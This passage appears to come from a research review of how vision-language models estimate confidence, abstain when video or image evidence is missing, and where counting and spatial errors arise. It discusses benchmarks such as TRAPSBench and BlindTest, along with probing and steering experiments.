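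The test should also check whether a model's wider ranges go with its larger errors. Epstein and colleagues adjusted their models' ranges after the fact, which raised coverage to 99% and improved the Winkler score by 54%. But a model could also reach the right coverage by adding the same margin to every estimate, regardless of how uncertain each one is, much as a model that reports 57% confidence in every answer can have an ECE of zero. A user with a blurred photograph needs a wider range for that photograph than for a clear one.

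People should give ranges for the same pictures, because a model shouldn't have to give narrower ranges than a careful person could justify.

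## Declining to answer when the evidence is missing

A percentage or a range is useful only if the picture contains some evidence about the answer. If a wall hides the end of a race, the most useful answer is that the video doesn't show who won. Declining to answer because the evidence doesn't settle the question is called abstention.

A model that estimates its confidence still needs a threshold below which it declines to answer, which depends on the use. Someone laying a table may want the model's best guess at the number of cups even if it is only 60% likely to be right. A reviewer of police footage would probably rather be told that the recording doesn't show whether an officer drew a gun than be given a guess. Low confidence can also come from the model's own weakness rather than missing evidence, as when a die lies in plain view but the model can't tell whether it is green or blue.

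*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) measured GPT-4o's confidence separately from its threshold for answering, using only text questions. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 four-option factual questions with no way to decline, and got 63.7% right. It was then given the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining and a warning that some might have no correct answer, although all of them did. It abstained on 56.6%. Its token probabilities from the first round, rescaled to match its accuracy, predicted these abstentions much better than question difficulty did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

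With that threshold, GPT-4o gave about 34 fewer right answers and about 23 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions than in the first round. Other models given the same option abstained at rates from 4% to 82%, so a high rate may only mean a high threshold. A threshold also can't catch errors made with near-total confidence. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three vision-language models denied or misread plainly visible things with confidence above 99%.

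### A score for abstaining at the right time

In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) test each model on matched pairs of items, one answerable and one not, because a model that replied "I don't know" to everything would score 100% on a benchmark that counted only correct abstentions. They built the benchmark at Meta and released it in August, with 1,404 pairs based on videos from a physics simulator.

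In 202 of the pairs, the unanswerable video hides the outcome, for instance behind a wall. In another 500, the video stops while dice are still tumbling or a ball has yet to settle on a seesaw, and the result depends on tiny differences that the frames don't show. The remaining 702 pairs keep the complete video and change the question. Some of these questions ask for a detail that no video could show, and others are nonsensical, such as "What is the weight of the red color?"

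The 16 models, counting different reasoning settings separately, answered in their own words. A panel of three models, including one of the 16, read the answers without seeing the videos and voted on whether each was an abstention and whether it was correct. In the standard prompt, the models were told that they were part of a robot, that their output would guide real-time control, and that they should finish with a final answer, but abstaining wasn't mentioned. The results therefore reflect some pressure to answer, possibly more than a casual user would apply.

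Pramono and colleagues' score is the Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score:

PECS = accuracy × max(0, correct abstention − false abstention)

Accuracy is the share of answerable items the model gets right. Correct abstention is the share of unanswerable items it declines, and false abstention is the share of answerable items it declines. A model that always abstains scores zero because its accuracy is zero and the two abstention rates cancel out. A model that never abstains also scores zero, even if it gets every answerable item right.

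The table shows the results for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort with the standard prompt.

| Why the item is unanswerable | Accuracy | Correct abstention | False abstention | PECS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden outcome | 80.7% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.009 |
| Unobservable detail | 80.4% | 13.7% | 0.8% | 0.103 |
| Video cut short | 60.7% | 6.1% | 0.1% | 0.036 |
| Nonsensical question | 55.0% | 14.6% | 0.0% | 0.080 |
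| Average | 69.2% | 9.1% | 0.4% | 0.057 |

For the videos cut short, the score is 0.607 × (0.061 − 0.001) = 0.036. The published overall score, 0.057, is the average of the four scores in the last column. Putting the average rates into the formula gives 0.060, so those averages alone aren't enough to reproduce the leaderboard exactly.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best PECS score with the standard prompt, 0.292. It declined 49% of the unanswerable items and only 1.5% of the answerable ones. PECS can never exceed accuracy, so a score this low reflects both mistakes about physics and a failure to abstain. The average also gives half its weight to faulty questions. On the two sets where the video itself lacks the evidence, GPT-5 at medium effort abstained on only about 4% of the unanswerable items.

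PECS scores abstention by whether the video shows the answer, regardless of whether the model can make it out. In an earlier version of the benchmark, models correctly named the colour on top of a die 25.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing among six colours. A model that reads dice this badly would be honest to say it doesn't know, but PECS would count that as false abstention whenever the die had landed in full view.

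The judging was also generous, because the judges had instructions to count "neither" as an abstention when a question asked for a choice. Pramono and colleagues give the example of a Qwen model concluding that a ball would not enter either bin, which they call correct hesitation, but this is a prediction and possibly a wrong one.

Before publication, the researchers discarded 24 faulty pairs, corrected 22 and tested the models again. They did not retest the models on the nonsensical questions, 50 of which have no results, so each average covers 1,354 pairs.

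### What the models overlooked

When the prompt also told models not to guess and to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, GPT-5 at medium effort abstained on 57% of the unanswerable items, up from 9%. The best score rose to 0.568, which Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved with a low reasoning budget.

Models that failed to abstain usually described something that the video didn't show, rather than just guessing. This was true of between 87% and 99% of the answers in samples of about 100 failures from each of six models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, reported that a hidden object hit a wall at 3.2 seconds and bounced back.

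Reasoning helped some models decline to answer, but not others. In the earlier version of the benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained correctly more often with reasoning on, by 4 to 13 points depending on the dataset. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL declined 71.7% of the nonsensical questions, while the version without reasoning declined 82.3%. In 24% of the sampled failures, the reasoning version expressed doubt but answered anyway.

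Pramono and colleagues also report that, in the earlier version of the benchmark, a typical model detected impossible questions about four times as readily as missing visual evidence. Using corrected results where they exist lowers that ratio to about three, though this calculation mixes tests run months apart. Some of the extreme ratios have shrunk much further. GPT-5 at medium effort originally declined to answer 14.6% of the nonsensical questions and 0.1% of the questions about videos cut short, a ratio of 197. With the corrected videos, the second figure rose to 6.1%, so the ratio is now between two and three.

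The difference may depend as much on how obvious the problem is as on whether it lies in the question or the video. Asking for the weight of a colour is plainly absurd, but a video that stops a moment too early looks normal. When the question asked for an unobservable detail, which is a subtler fault, the typical ratio was only about two. Obviousness also mattered among the videos. In the earlier version, models abstained 41.4% of the time when asked which of two balls came out of a tunnel first, but never when asked whether a block would slide off.

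### Do models register what is missing?

Pramono and colleagues argue that models register the missing evidence internally but don't express it in their answers. They base this partly on the effect of the added instruction to watch for the problem, which raised GPT-5's correct abstentions by 48 points and its false abstentions by only 1.5. If the instruction had merely made GPT-5 more cautious, false abstentions would have risen much more. With the instruction, GPT-5 could evidently tell many of the answerable and unanswerable items apart, although this doesn't show that it had registered the problem before the instruction was added.

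Photographs give a similar result, with a larger side effect. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) found that three commercial models declined only 16.3% of unanswerable questions when simply asked for an answer. When asked whether each question was answerable, the models rejected 94.9% of the unanswerable ones. They also rejected about 32% of the answerable ones, so some of the apparent gain came from a general tendency to reject questions.

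To test whether a model's internal activity differs between answerable and unanswerable items without such instructions, Pramono and colleagues trained probes on the activity of Qwen3-VL-8B. Within a single dataset, the probes probably detect the look of a wall rather than any judgment about evidence. They reached a perfect AUROC from the network's first layer, which the researchers attribute to visible differences between the videos. The researchers rely instead on probes trained on one dataset and tested on another.

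| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | AUROC on items the model wrongly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden outcome | Nonsensical question | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Video cut short | Hidden outcome | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Hidden outcome | Video cut short | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Nonsensical question | Unobservable detail | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The first row best addresses the concern that the probe had only learned what a wall looks like. Both items in a nonsensical-question pair use the same video, so such a probe would do no better than chance. The last column compares unanswerable items that the model answered anyway with their answerable partners. Its high values suggest that the information distinguishing the two was often present even when the model failed to abstain.

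The probe results still don't show that models have a general sense of when evidence is missing. The researchers picked the best of 37 layers for each pair of datasets after seeing the test results, which inflates the figures. Some of the best results came from the second layer, which seems early for a judgment about whether the evidence is sufficient. A probe might also respond to anything odd about the input, since walls and nonsensical questions are both unusual. The result in the last row of the table is close to chance, even though both of its datasets consist of faulty questions.

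He and Chen found that on part of an older benchmark, a probe given only the image identified the unanswerable items with over 99% accuracy, because their makers had blanked out cells in tables. They therefore built a test from unedited photographs, in which neither the image nor the question alone revealed whether a question was answerable. Internal model activity still separated answerable from unanswerable questions there, with an AUROC of about 0.9. But when they applied an existing method based on linear probes to two other benchmarks, its AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.57 and 0.56. Internal activity does seem to carry information about whether a question is answerable, but a probe that finds it in one kind of question may miss it in another.

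A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so Pramono and colleagues tried steering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it runs. They took the average difference in activity between unanswerable and answerable items in one dataset and added it to a single layer while the model worked on another dataset. With the prompt that allowed "I don't know", abstention on answerable items rose from 11% to 54%. Subtracting the difference cut abstention on unanswerable items from 67% to 32%.

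This is good evidence that the direction controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents knowledge. In one combination, steering made Qwen3-VL-8B decline 90% of the questions about videos that showed the outcome, even though it could have answered them from what was shown. The added activity might represent missing evidence, but it might equally represent caution or a tendency to say "I don't know". Pramono and colleagues acknowledge this, but favour the first reading because the effect carries over between videos and questions. They leave open whether the model's ordinary abstentions depend on the same activity.

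Other results also suggest that steering acts on the model's output. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) reports that changing activity associated with refusal altered whether models abstained, even though the image stayed the same. No single signal seems to cover every kind of missing evidence. In TRAPSBench, the direction from videos cut short worked well on other such videos but hardly at all when the outcome was hidden. In *Dr. No* (2026), Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues steered a different model and had the most success when the image and the question didn't match, and less when the right answer was missing from the options.

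Kumaran and colleagues' steering experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears that a model's confidence controls whether it answers. When they steered Gemma 3 27B, an open text model, from low to high confidence, its abstention rate fell from 66.5% to 7.0%. They attribute 67% of the effect to a change in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule for using it. However, they measured the change in confidence as probability moving from the abstention option to the other options. Because the model picks the most probable option, this is almost the same as abstaining less, so attributing 67% of the effect to it explains little.

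The accuracy figures from that experiment suggest that Gemma was poor at choosing which questions to decline. When steering raised the share of questions it answered from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on those answers fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. The questions it had declined before steering were therefore not much harder for it than the ones it had answered.

GPT-4o's first-round confidence, recorded before it could abstain, predicted which questions it later declined. This is the better evidence in the study, and it supports the idea that models use an internal estimate when deciding whether to answer. But every question had a correct answer among the options, so the estimate concerned GPT-4o's memory of facts. Judging that a video lacks the evidence is a different task, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other.

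### Newer models and real recordings

TRAPSBench is a narrow test that uses simulated balls and dice, and the newest models it covers date from early 2026. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested models on spatial questions. When objects were hidden, no model exceeded 55% on both precision (the share of its abstentions that were justified) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions it declined).

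The latest results, from November, are better. For *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,721 questions about 598 clips of household activities and other everyday tasks. When asked only for a brief answer, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra declined 47.9% of the unanswerable questions and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash declined 39.4%. When the prompt offered a choice between answering, guessing and refusing, these rates rose to 78.0% and 86.2%, and neither model refused more than 0.5% of the answerable questions. The rates aren't directly comparable with those in TRAPSBench because the videos and prompts differ, but giving models the option to refuse clearly still makes a large difference.

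Tests that only remove the picture would make these models look better at declining than they are. On a smaller set of questions, GPT-6.1 Terra declined 73.0% when a blank clip replaced the video, but only 40.0% when an ordinary clip lacked the answer. Even when given the option to refuse, it declined only 65.3% of the unanswerable questions about details too small or blurred to make out, compared with about 84% when the detail was hidden or out of frame. An unreadable label still looks like evidence, and a model can easily fill in a likely brand name.

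Many real questions fall between answerable and unanswerable. In one clip, a worker scrapes a patch of floor next to finished flooring, and the question is what work will follow. The video doesn't show it, but the finished floor is a good clue, so the best response is an answer worded as a guess. Without prompting, GPT-6.1 Terra gave the answer that the clue supported on 85.5% of such questions, but worded it as a guess on only 3.3%. When offered the three choices, it gave a suitable guess on 49.8% and refused 19.6%. TRAPSBench has no category for such guesses. Its judges count "I'm not sure, but probably left" as an answer, so on an unanswerable item that response scores no better than "left".

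Training a model to refuse can make it refuse too often. Zhang and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse whenever the answer wasn't visible. Given the choice to answer, make a hedged guess or refuse, it then refused 99.2% of the unanswerable questions, but also 91.6% of those with a useful clue and 15.7% of those that the video answered. A second version was trained on the same examples, but with 147 of the refusals replaced by hedged guesses. It made suitable guesses on 40.4% of the questions with a clue, up from 1.6% before training, and refused only 2.1% of the answerable ones.

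## Where the visual evidence is lost

Refusing to answer makes sense when the video doesn't show the answer, but most counting and position errors involve things in plain view. If a photograph shows five cups and a model answers "four", the error occurred while the model was processing the image or producing its answer. Researchers have proposed three explanations for such errors.

| Explanation | What happens to the fifth cup | What researchers should find |
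|---|---|---|
| Capture failure | The vision encoder's output doesn't distinguish it from its neighbour | No probe can recover the count from the encoder's output |
| Overriding prior | The encoder captures it, but the model's expectation of four cups outweighs it | Wrong answers cluster on the expected number, mostly on unusual pictures |
| Readout failure | The count of five exists inside the model, but the answer doesn't reflect it | A probe recovers "five" from the language model while the answer is "four" |

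These explanations overlap. An overriding prior and a readout failure can both occur only if the encoder captured the cup, and a strong prior could be the reason the right count doesn't reach the answer. A successful probe of the encoder is therefore evidence against a capture failure, but it doesn't show what went wrong afterwards.

### What the encoder captures

In the common design, the encoder processes the picture without any information about the question. A person asked whether two circles touch can look closely at the gap, but the encoder has to represent the whole picture with no indication of which part will matter. In 2024 this seemed a good explanation of why models failed at very simple tasks. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton et al., 2024) attributed the failures to the conversion of images into a form the language model can use. It also suggested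 that encoders trained mostly on natural photographs might not record the exact size and position of a shape on a white page.

The BlindTest benchmark has seven tasks, such as counting overlapping circles and finding the circled letter in a word. The errors looked like the result of blurred vision. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four main models, counted overlapping circles correctly 66% of the time, and 100% of the time when the researchers moved the circles apart.

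The final version of the paper gives evidence that, on two tasks, the encoder captured the visual detail and the language model received it. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained probes on the encoders of two small open models to judge whether two circles overlap and how often two lines cross. The probes were right at least 99.47% of the time, and did equally well on the output of the projection, which feeds the language model. The models themselves scored 73% and 84% on the circles, where guessing gives 50%, and 33% and 38% on the lines, where guessing gives 33%.

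These were the simplest tasks in BlindTest, with only two or three possible answers, so the encoder could still lose detail in harder pictures. Chen and colleagues, who created the BabyVision puzzles, argue that detail is lost when a model has to put what it sees into words. The route of one line through a tangle, for example, is hard to describe, and people usually trace it with a finger or pencil. The researchers therefore made a second version of the test, with 280 questions that image generators answer by drawing on the picture. They report promising gains on following lines and spotting small differences, although the generators were unreliable overall.

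The generators are different systems from the models that answered in words, so the answer format may not explain the difference in results. However, if a single model could draw the right path but not describe it, its encoder must have captured the path. Chen and colleagues' argument therefore fits a failure to read out the visual evidence better than a failure to capture it.

### Tracing the shapes through the layers

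Le and colleagues looked for where models lose information about the shapes in CountingTricks, their test with plain shapes. They attached small object detectors at three points in several open models: after the encoder, after the projection, and inside the language model. Each detector had about two million parameters and learned to locate the shapes from the model's internal activity. They scored the detectors by average precision, which is 1 if a detector finds every shape and reports no false ones. A location counted as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least half of the total area they covered.

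The score was highest after the projection and fell by almost half in the language model, from 0.554 to 0.282 in Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.705 to 0.372 in Qwen3-VL. About 89% of the attention in the language layers went to text and 11% to the picture. Le and colleagues conclude that the visual evidence fades in these layers, where expectations learned from text take over.

The drop in the score is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The projection receives only the encoder's output, so it can't contain more information about the picture, yet its score was higher. The score must therefore depend partly on how easily a detector can extract the locations, and the later drop may mean only that they had become harder to extract. A model that counts correctly might also lose the locations, because it no longer needs them once it has counted the shapes. A better test would compare pictures the model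 counted correctly with pictures it miscounted.

The attention figures are also inconclusive. Text items can carry information from the picture that was added in earlier layers, so attention to text may still pass on visual evidence. Mann and colleagues also found almost no relation between where a model's attention went and whether its answer was right.

Altered pictures provide better evidence that a model's prior overrides the image. On VLMBias, about three quarters of all answers were the expected number. Similarly, when Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted a group of more than five overlapping circles on BlindTest, it answered "five" 99.74% of the time, probably because the Olympic logo has five rings.

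*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports the same tendency with classic optical illusions. Many models kept their original answer after the researchers changed the image so that a different answer was right. But the paper lists low image resolution as a possible cause, and a model that can't detect the change will also repeat its answer. The evidence that a prior caused the error is strongest when a probe shows that the encoder captured the change, as with the extra leg in the one small model that Vo and colleagues examined.

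### From a successful probe to a faulty readout

El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, looked for the correct count inside the language model. They tested two InternVL2 and two Qwen3-VL models, with one to eight billion parameters, on five datasets. Four of the datasets each contain 1,170 drawings of one to nine separate shapes, and differ in whether the colours and shapes vary. The fifth, CountBench, contains photographs.

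The researchers recorded the model's activity in every layer at the last text item before the answer, and trained three kinds of probe on it. One predicted the true count, another predicted the model's answer, and the third predicted whether that answer was wrong. They scored the probes by F1, where 100% is perfect.

On the drawings, all but the simplest type of probe recovered the true count with an F1 above 80%, and the scores were nearly perfect for Qwen3-VL-8B. Probes could read the true count in earlier layers than the model's own answer, which was clearest near the final layers. Probes that predicted errors scored above 90% on InternVL2-1B, although that model was right on only about a quarter of the drawings. El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that models often encode the right count even when they give a wrong answer.

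Their argument has three steps:

1. A probe recovers the correct count from the model's internal activity.
2. The model therefore has the correct count.
3. The model still answers wrongly, so the fault is in the readout.

The objection to step 1 is that the probe may have found something that varies with the count rather than the count itself. All the shapes in the drawings have a fixed size, so the total coloured area grows with the number of shapes, and a probe could estimate the count from it. The photographs don't have this regularity, and El-Shangiti and colleagues report that their findings hold there too.

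The error probes have a similar weakness. Models make more mistakes on crowded pictures, so a probe could predict errors by detecting crowding. El-Shangiti and colleagues think this explains the high scores of error probes trained on the encoder, but it could also explain the scores of those trained on the language model. The high F1 for InternVL2-1B is also less impressive because the model was wrong about three quarters of the time. If F1 was calculated with wrong answers as the positive class, a probe that always predicted an error would score about 85%.

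Step 2 treats information that a probe can extract as information that the model has. A photograph of five cups also contains the count, because a program could work it out from the pixels, but the camera hasn't counted the cups. A probe trained on many labelled examples may do some of the counting itself.

*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* shows how much a probe's training can matter. The task in its benchmark, BedBench, is to count the blocks of each colour in an object made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks, shown from two opposite sides. People gave the full set of counts correctly 93.3% of the time, and the best of 16 models did so 7.2% of the time. Simple probes trained on 100 objects recovered the full set for at most 3.5% of objects. A more flexible probe trained on 800 objects recovered it for 65.0%, using only the input to the language model in Qwen3.5-27B. Qwen3.5-27B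 itself scored 3.0%. The probes' scores were still rising as the researchers added training examples. The input contained enough information to work out the counts, but that doesn't mean the model had worked them out.

El-Shangiti and colleagues have a stronger case for step 2 because their simpler probes did nearly as well as their most flexible one. They also probed the language model at the point where it was about to answer, so the count, or something closely related to it, had already reached that point.

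Step 3 can fail even if the model has the count, because a prior might outweigh it. El-Shangiti and colleagues compared the weights of probes for the true count with those of probes for the model's answer. For two of the four probe types, the weights pointed in almost unrelated directions, and they infer that the answer draws on different activity from that which holds the true count. But two probes trained on identical labels can also end up with very different weights, so the comparison needs such a pair as a baseline.

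BedBench offers stronger evidence that the fault is in the language model. Training only the language model in Qwen3.5-27B, with the encoder and projection unchanged, raised its score from 3.0% to 68.6%. Before this training, the model may have lacked a reliable way to work out the counts, and it may have learned one from the 800 training examples. The result therefore doesn't show that the model already had the right counts but didn't output them.

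The trained model then showed something closer to a pure readout failure. When asked which colours were most common, it answered correctly 35.0% of the time from the pictures, but 74.2% of the time when the researchers gave it its own counts as text. For objects whose colours it had counted perfectly, it was correct 40.8% of the time from the pictures and 99.4% from the counts. The model could count the colours and answer from the counts, but it didn't combine the two steps when it had only the pictures.

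### Changing the model's internal activity

If the model has the right count and fails to use it, strengthening that count should improve the answer. El-Shangiti and colleagues tested this by steering InternVL2-1B, the smallest of their models:

d = (w_c − w_a) / ‖w_c − w_a‖

x′ = x + α × RMS(x) × d

Here x is one layer's activity just before the model answers, and x′ is that activity after steering. The vectors w_c and w_a are the probe's weights for the correct count and the model's original answer. RMS(x) is the typical size of the numbers in x, and α sets the steering strength.

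On drawings with mixed colours and shapes, steering at the best strength raised accuracy from about 27% to 46%. On two of the other sets, it raised accuracy by 6 to 8 points. Steering in random directions didn't help, and strong steering in any direction lowered accuracy.

The researchers needed the correct count to calculate the steering direction d, so the experiment gave the model the answer it was supposed to contain already. The experiment shows that d influences the answer, but not that the model had the right count before steering. A useful control would be to steer toward a wrong number. If that worked equally well, d would just be a way to make the model output a chosen number. Even with the right count supplied, the model was wrong more than half the time.

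El-Shangiti and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't require the correct count. When an error probe flagged an answer, they told the model in a second prompt that it was definitely wrong and asked for the correct count. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points on average. The largest gain was 15.6 points, from 34.6% to 50.2%, for InternVL2-4B on one set. Challenging every answer in that set raised accuracy to 50.9%, so most of the gain there came from asking again rather than from the probe's selection.

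The second answers suggest that the models differ in how much information they hold about the correct count. InternVL2-1B corrected between 8% and 17% of the errors the probes detected, depending on the dataset and the probe. Choosing at random among the other eight numbers would correct 12.5%, so there is little sign that the model had the correct count available. Qwen3-VL-8B corrected between 25% and 61%, but it may have counted again instead of retrieving a count it already had.

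Le and colleagues tried to make models rely more on the picture by training them with a penalty for paying it too little attention:

Penalty = max(0, 0.4 − s)

Here s is the share of attention that goes to the picture while the model writes its answer, so the penalty disappears once the share reaches 40%. The table compares accuracy after training on counting, with and without the penalty.

| Test | Ovis 2.5 | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
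|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn circles | 84.9% → 85.2% | 18.2% → 30.4% | 63.1% → 53.7% |
| Photographs, validation set | 17.5% → 17.7% | 20.3% → 18.2% | 16.9% → 17.7% |
| Photographs, test set | 16.6% → 16.1% | 14.0% → 13.4% | 14.4% → 14.9% |

The only large gain, for Qwen3-VL on circles, is large mostly because ordinary training made the model worse. The model scored 48.1% on circles before any training, and the penalty only limited the drop from that score. Le and colleagues accept that more attention to the picture isn't enough and suggest that models also need to attend to the right places.

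Sengupta and colleagues changed attention directly, without any training. Qwen3-VL-8B originally counted 33% of their textured drawings correctly. Doubling the weight on the picture in every layer cut accuracy to 7%, and halving it cut accuracy to 10%. Two settings tied for the best accuracy, 37%. One increased attention to the picture from layer to layer, and the other decreased it. If too little attention were the problem, these opposite changes should not have had the same effect.

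The most consistent gains came from using a separate program to find the objects and then increasing the model's attention only to them. Doing this in the late layers, while reducing attention to the background, raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 33% to 35% on the drawings and from 22% to 26% on photographs, but lowered Kimi-VL's accuracy on both. Qwen3-VL-8B's gains are small, given that the method provides the location of every object.

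### Giving the model a correct description

Another way to separate seeing from reasoning is to give the model a correct description of the scene and ask the same question again. If the model then answers correctly, its reasoning was good enough and it probably misread the picture. Li and Yu (*From Hallucination to Grounding*, 2026) did this with CRISP, a benchmark of 9,839 questions about 1,162 indoor and street scenes. Their descriptions, called scene graphs, list each object's size, its distance from the camera, and its distance and direction from other objects.

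All 13 models improved when they received the correct graph along with the picture, and Gemini 2.5 Flash improved most, by 30.3%. With the graph alone, models answered about 80% of the questions correctly, so some errors remained even without a picture to misread. The commercial models gained most on questions that combine several facts, while the open models gained mainly on questions that require looking up a single fact, so weak reasoning seems to limit the open models as well.

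The gains overstate how much of the problem comes from perception. Li and Yu withheld the camera's properties, so the graph supplies exact distances that even careful inspection of a single photograph couldn't provide. The graph also makes the reasoning easier by presenting the facts in a convenient form.

Li and Yu also found evidence of a readout failure without using probes. They asked the models to write their own graphs, and a simple program worked out answers from each graph. For the commercial models, these answers were often better than the models' direct answers, so the models could evidently describe the scene well enough to answer better than they did.

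All the models except Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower overall when given their own graphs, because they relied on mistakes in the graphs even though they also had the picture. But on questions that combine several facts, most models did better with their own imperfect graph than without one.

Some open models' graphs contained little information from the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's graphs scored 42.7 out of 100 with the picture and 39.5 without it, so they consisted largely of typical sizes and distances. This fits a capture failure or an overriding prior better than a readout failure. Li and Yu caution that their categories describe model behavior and don't establish its cause.

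### Which explanation fits which error

A prior that overrides the visual evidence best explains the errors about extra legs and altered logos, because the wrong answers match the expected number and accuracy improves when the familiar surroundings are removed. A prior also seems to explain why LLaVA-1.6 gave the same distance for more than half of the object pairs, though the model may also have captured too little visual information to judge distance.

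Errors about touching circles and crossing lines seem to arise in the language model, at least in the two small models whose encoders were probed. Errors about the coloured blocks in BedBench also seem to arise there, possibly because the model never learned to work out the counts.

Failure by the encoder to capture the image remains most plausible as an explanation for errors on tiny or crowded shapes, because models are more accurate when the shapes are larger or further apart. But this pattern doesn't prove that the encoder lost the information. On BlindTest, models also did worse when two circles were close together, even though a probe could detect from the encoder's output whether they overlapped.

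Some errors don't fit any of the three explanations. GPT-5 still had trouble with the view from the side when the question described the arrangement in words, so its main difficulty was reasoning. In other cases, the encoder never received the information, such as a blink that falls between two sampled frames or the length of Husk's run.

Almost all the evidence about models' internals comes from open models, many of them small. Outside researchers can't probe the internals of the leading commercial models, so they infer the causes of errors from the models' answers. When GPT-5 says that a five-legged dog has four legs, the answer alone doesn't show whether the encoder missed the extra leg or the model's prior that dogs have four legs outweighed the visual evidence.

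## Why confidence stays high when the answer is wrong

A model that misses a dog's fifth leg could still show some doubt by answering "four, I think" or putting its confidence at 60%. Researchers have proposed several reasons why models so often don't. Some concern token probability, and others concern stated confidence or the choice between answering and abstaining. More than one may apply to the same answer.

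### Likely words and correct words

A word's token probability depends on how well the word fits both the text and the picture. People usually write that dogs have four legs, so after "This dog has", the word "four" can have a high probability even when the picture gives it little support.

How well a word fits the surrounding text can also make a model look less sure than it is, as probably happened with SmolVLM2-500M's photo descriptions. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of measuring confidence and found this problem in measures based on an answer's least probable tokens, which often penalised harmless choices of synonym or formatting. They averaged over the whole answer instead.

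One way to separate the two influences is to compare a word's probability with its probability when the picture is damaged. Du and colleagues used a formula of this kind as one step of a larger system:

log P′(y) = 1.5 × log P(y | picture) − 0.5 × log P(y | damaged picture)

Suppose "four" has a probability of 60% with the original picture and 90% with the damaged one, while "five" has 35% and 5%. The formula gives "five" the higher score (0.93 against 0.49) because "five" is seven times as likely with the original picture as with the damaged one. When Du and colleagues left this step out, average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 64.9% to 62.4%. This suggests that fit with the text causes some errors, but the effect is small and concerns accuracy, not confidence.

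Relying on the text doesn't by itself make a model overconfident. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model that has only been pretrained to predict text should be roughly calibrated. If its high probabilities were all too high, scaling them down would reduce its prediction error, so training would already have made that change. The paper reprints a chart in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The chart dates from 2023, but it suggests that later training causes part of the overconfidence.

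A model that is well calibrated on ordinary pictures may still make confident errors on unusual ones, such as a picture of a five-legged dog. The answer's fit with the text is a good explanation for those errors, but it is less convincing when a model miscounts plain circles, because the text doesn't favour one number so strongly.

Token probability can also be a useful warning. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* compared several signals of error for six open models on three benchmarks, and token probability was the best in 10 of the 18 pairings of model and benchmark. Its AUROC was 0.80 for LLaVA-1.5 on the POPE test, but Mann and colleagues had found only 0.54 for LLaVA-1.5 on the same test. The reason for the difference isn't clear, though the two studies used different samples of questions and may have read the probability at different points in the answer.

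### Confidence that hardly depends on the picture

The main purpose of *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, which Genpei Zhang published in September 2026, is to measure how much an answer depends on the part of the picture that the question is about. If the question is whether there is a spoon in the picture, a detection program looks for the spoon, and another program blurs it. The model then answers again. The Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the blurring:

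VSI = Σₜ p(t) × log [p(t) / p′(t)]

Here p(t) is the probability of token t with the original picture, and p′(t) is its probability with the blurred one. The VSI is zero if blurring doesn't change the probabilities. If "yes" falls from 90% to 80% and "no" rises from 10% to 20%, the VSI is about 0.04 with natural logarithms. Zhang calls an answer insensitive if its VSI is below 0.05, so the probabilities can still shift a little for an insensitive answer.

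Between 40% and 97% of answers were insensitive, depending on the model and benchmark, meaning that blurring part of the image barely changed their token probabilities. Their confidence therefore can't depend much on that part of the image. The models tended to be insensitive on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 between pairs of models.

Zhang also counted answers that were wrong, confident and insensitive, but only within the least sensitive fifth of each model's answers on each benchmark. An answer counted as "confident" if its confidence was above the model's own median for that benchmark. For most models, these answers made up 25% to 30% of that fifth on HallusionBench, which includes charts and illusions, 10% to 25% on MMVP, which tests basic visual features, and 5% to 15% on POPE. That is about 5% to 6%, 2% to 5%, and 1% to 3% of all answers, respectively.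 The full totals are probably higher, because many answers outside that fifth also had a VSI below 0.05.

Insensitivity can be reasonable, since a blurred spoon may still look like a spoon, or the rest of the table may make one likely. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of its answers wrong and none of the most sensitive fifth, so most insensitive answers were right. On MMVP, the least sensitive answers were wrong less often than the most sensitive ones (15% versus 25%).

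POPE's design creates a further problem, because about half of its questions ask about objects that aren't in the picture. The detection program still marked a region for more than 97% of the questions, so it must often have marked some other object. Blurring that object shouldn't change a correct "no".

For 83 pictures with low VSI, probes of the models' vision encoders distinguished the blurred version from the original 72% to 79% of the time, but the models' most likely token changed for only 2% to 11% of the pictures. Zhang concludes that the information reaches the encoder but doesn't affect the answer. However, a probe can detect that part of a picture is blurred without identifying what was there, so the result doesn't show that the encoder had recognised the spoon.

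Models are much more sensitive to the whole picture than to the region relevant to the question. When Zhang blurred the entire picture for a sample of 200 questions, only 6% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers stayed below 0.05, compared with about 42% when only the relevant region was blurred. A model can therefore depend on having a picture while making little use of the detail needed to answer the question.

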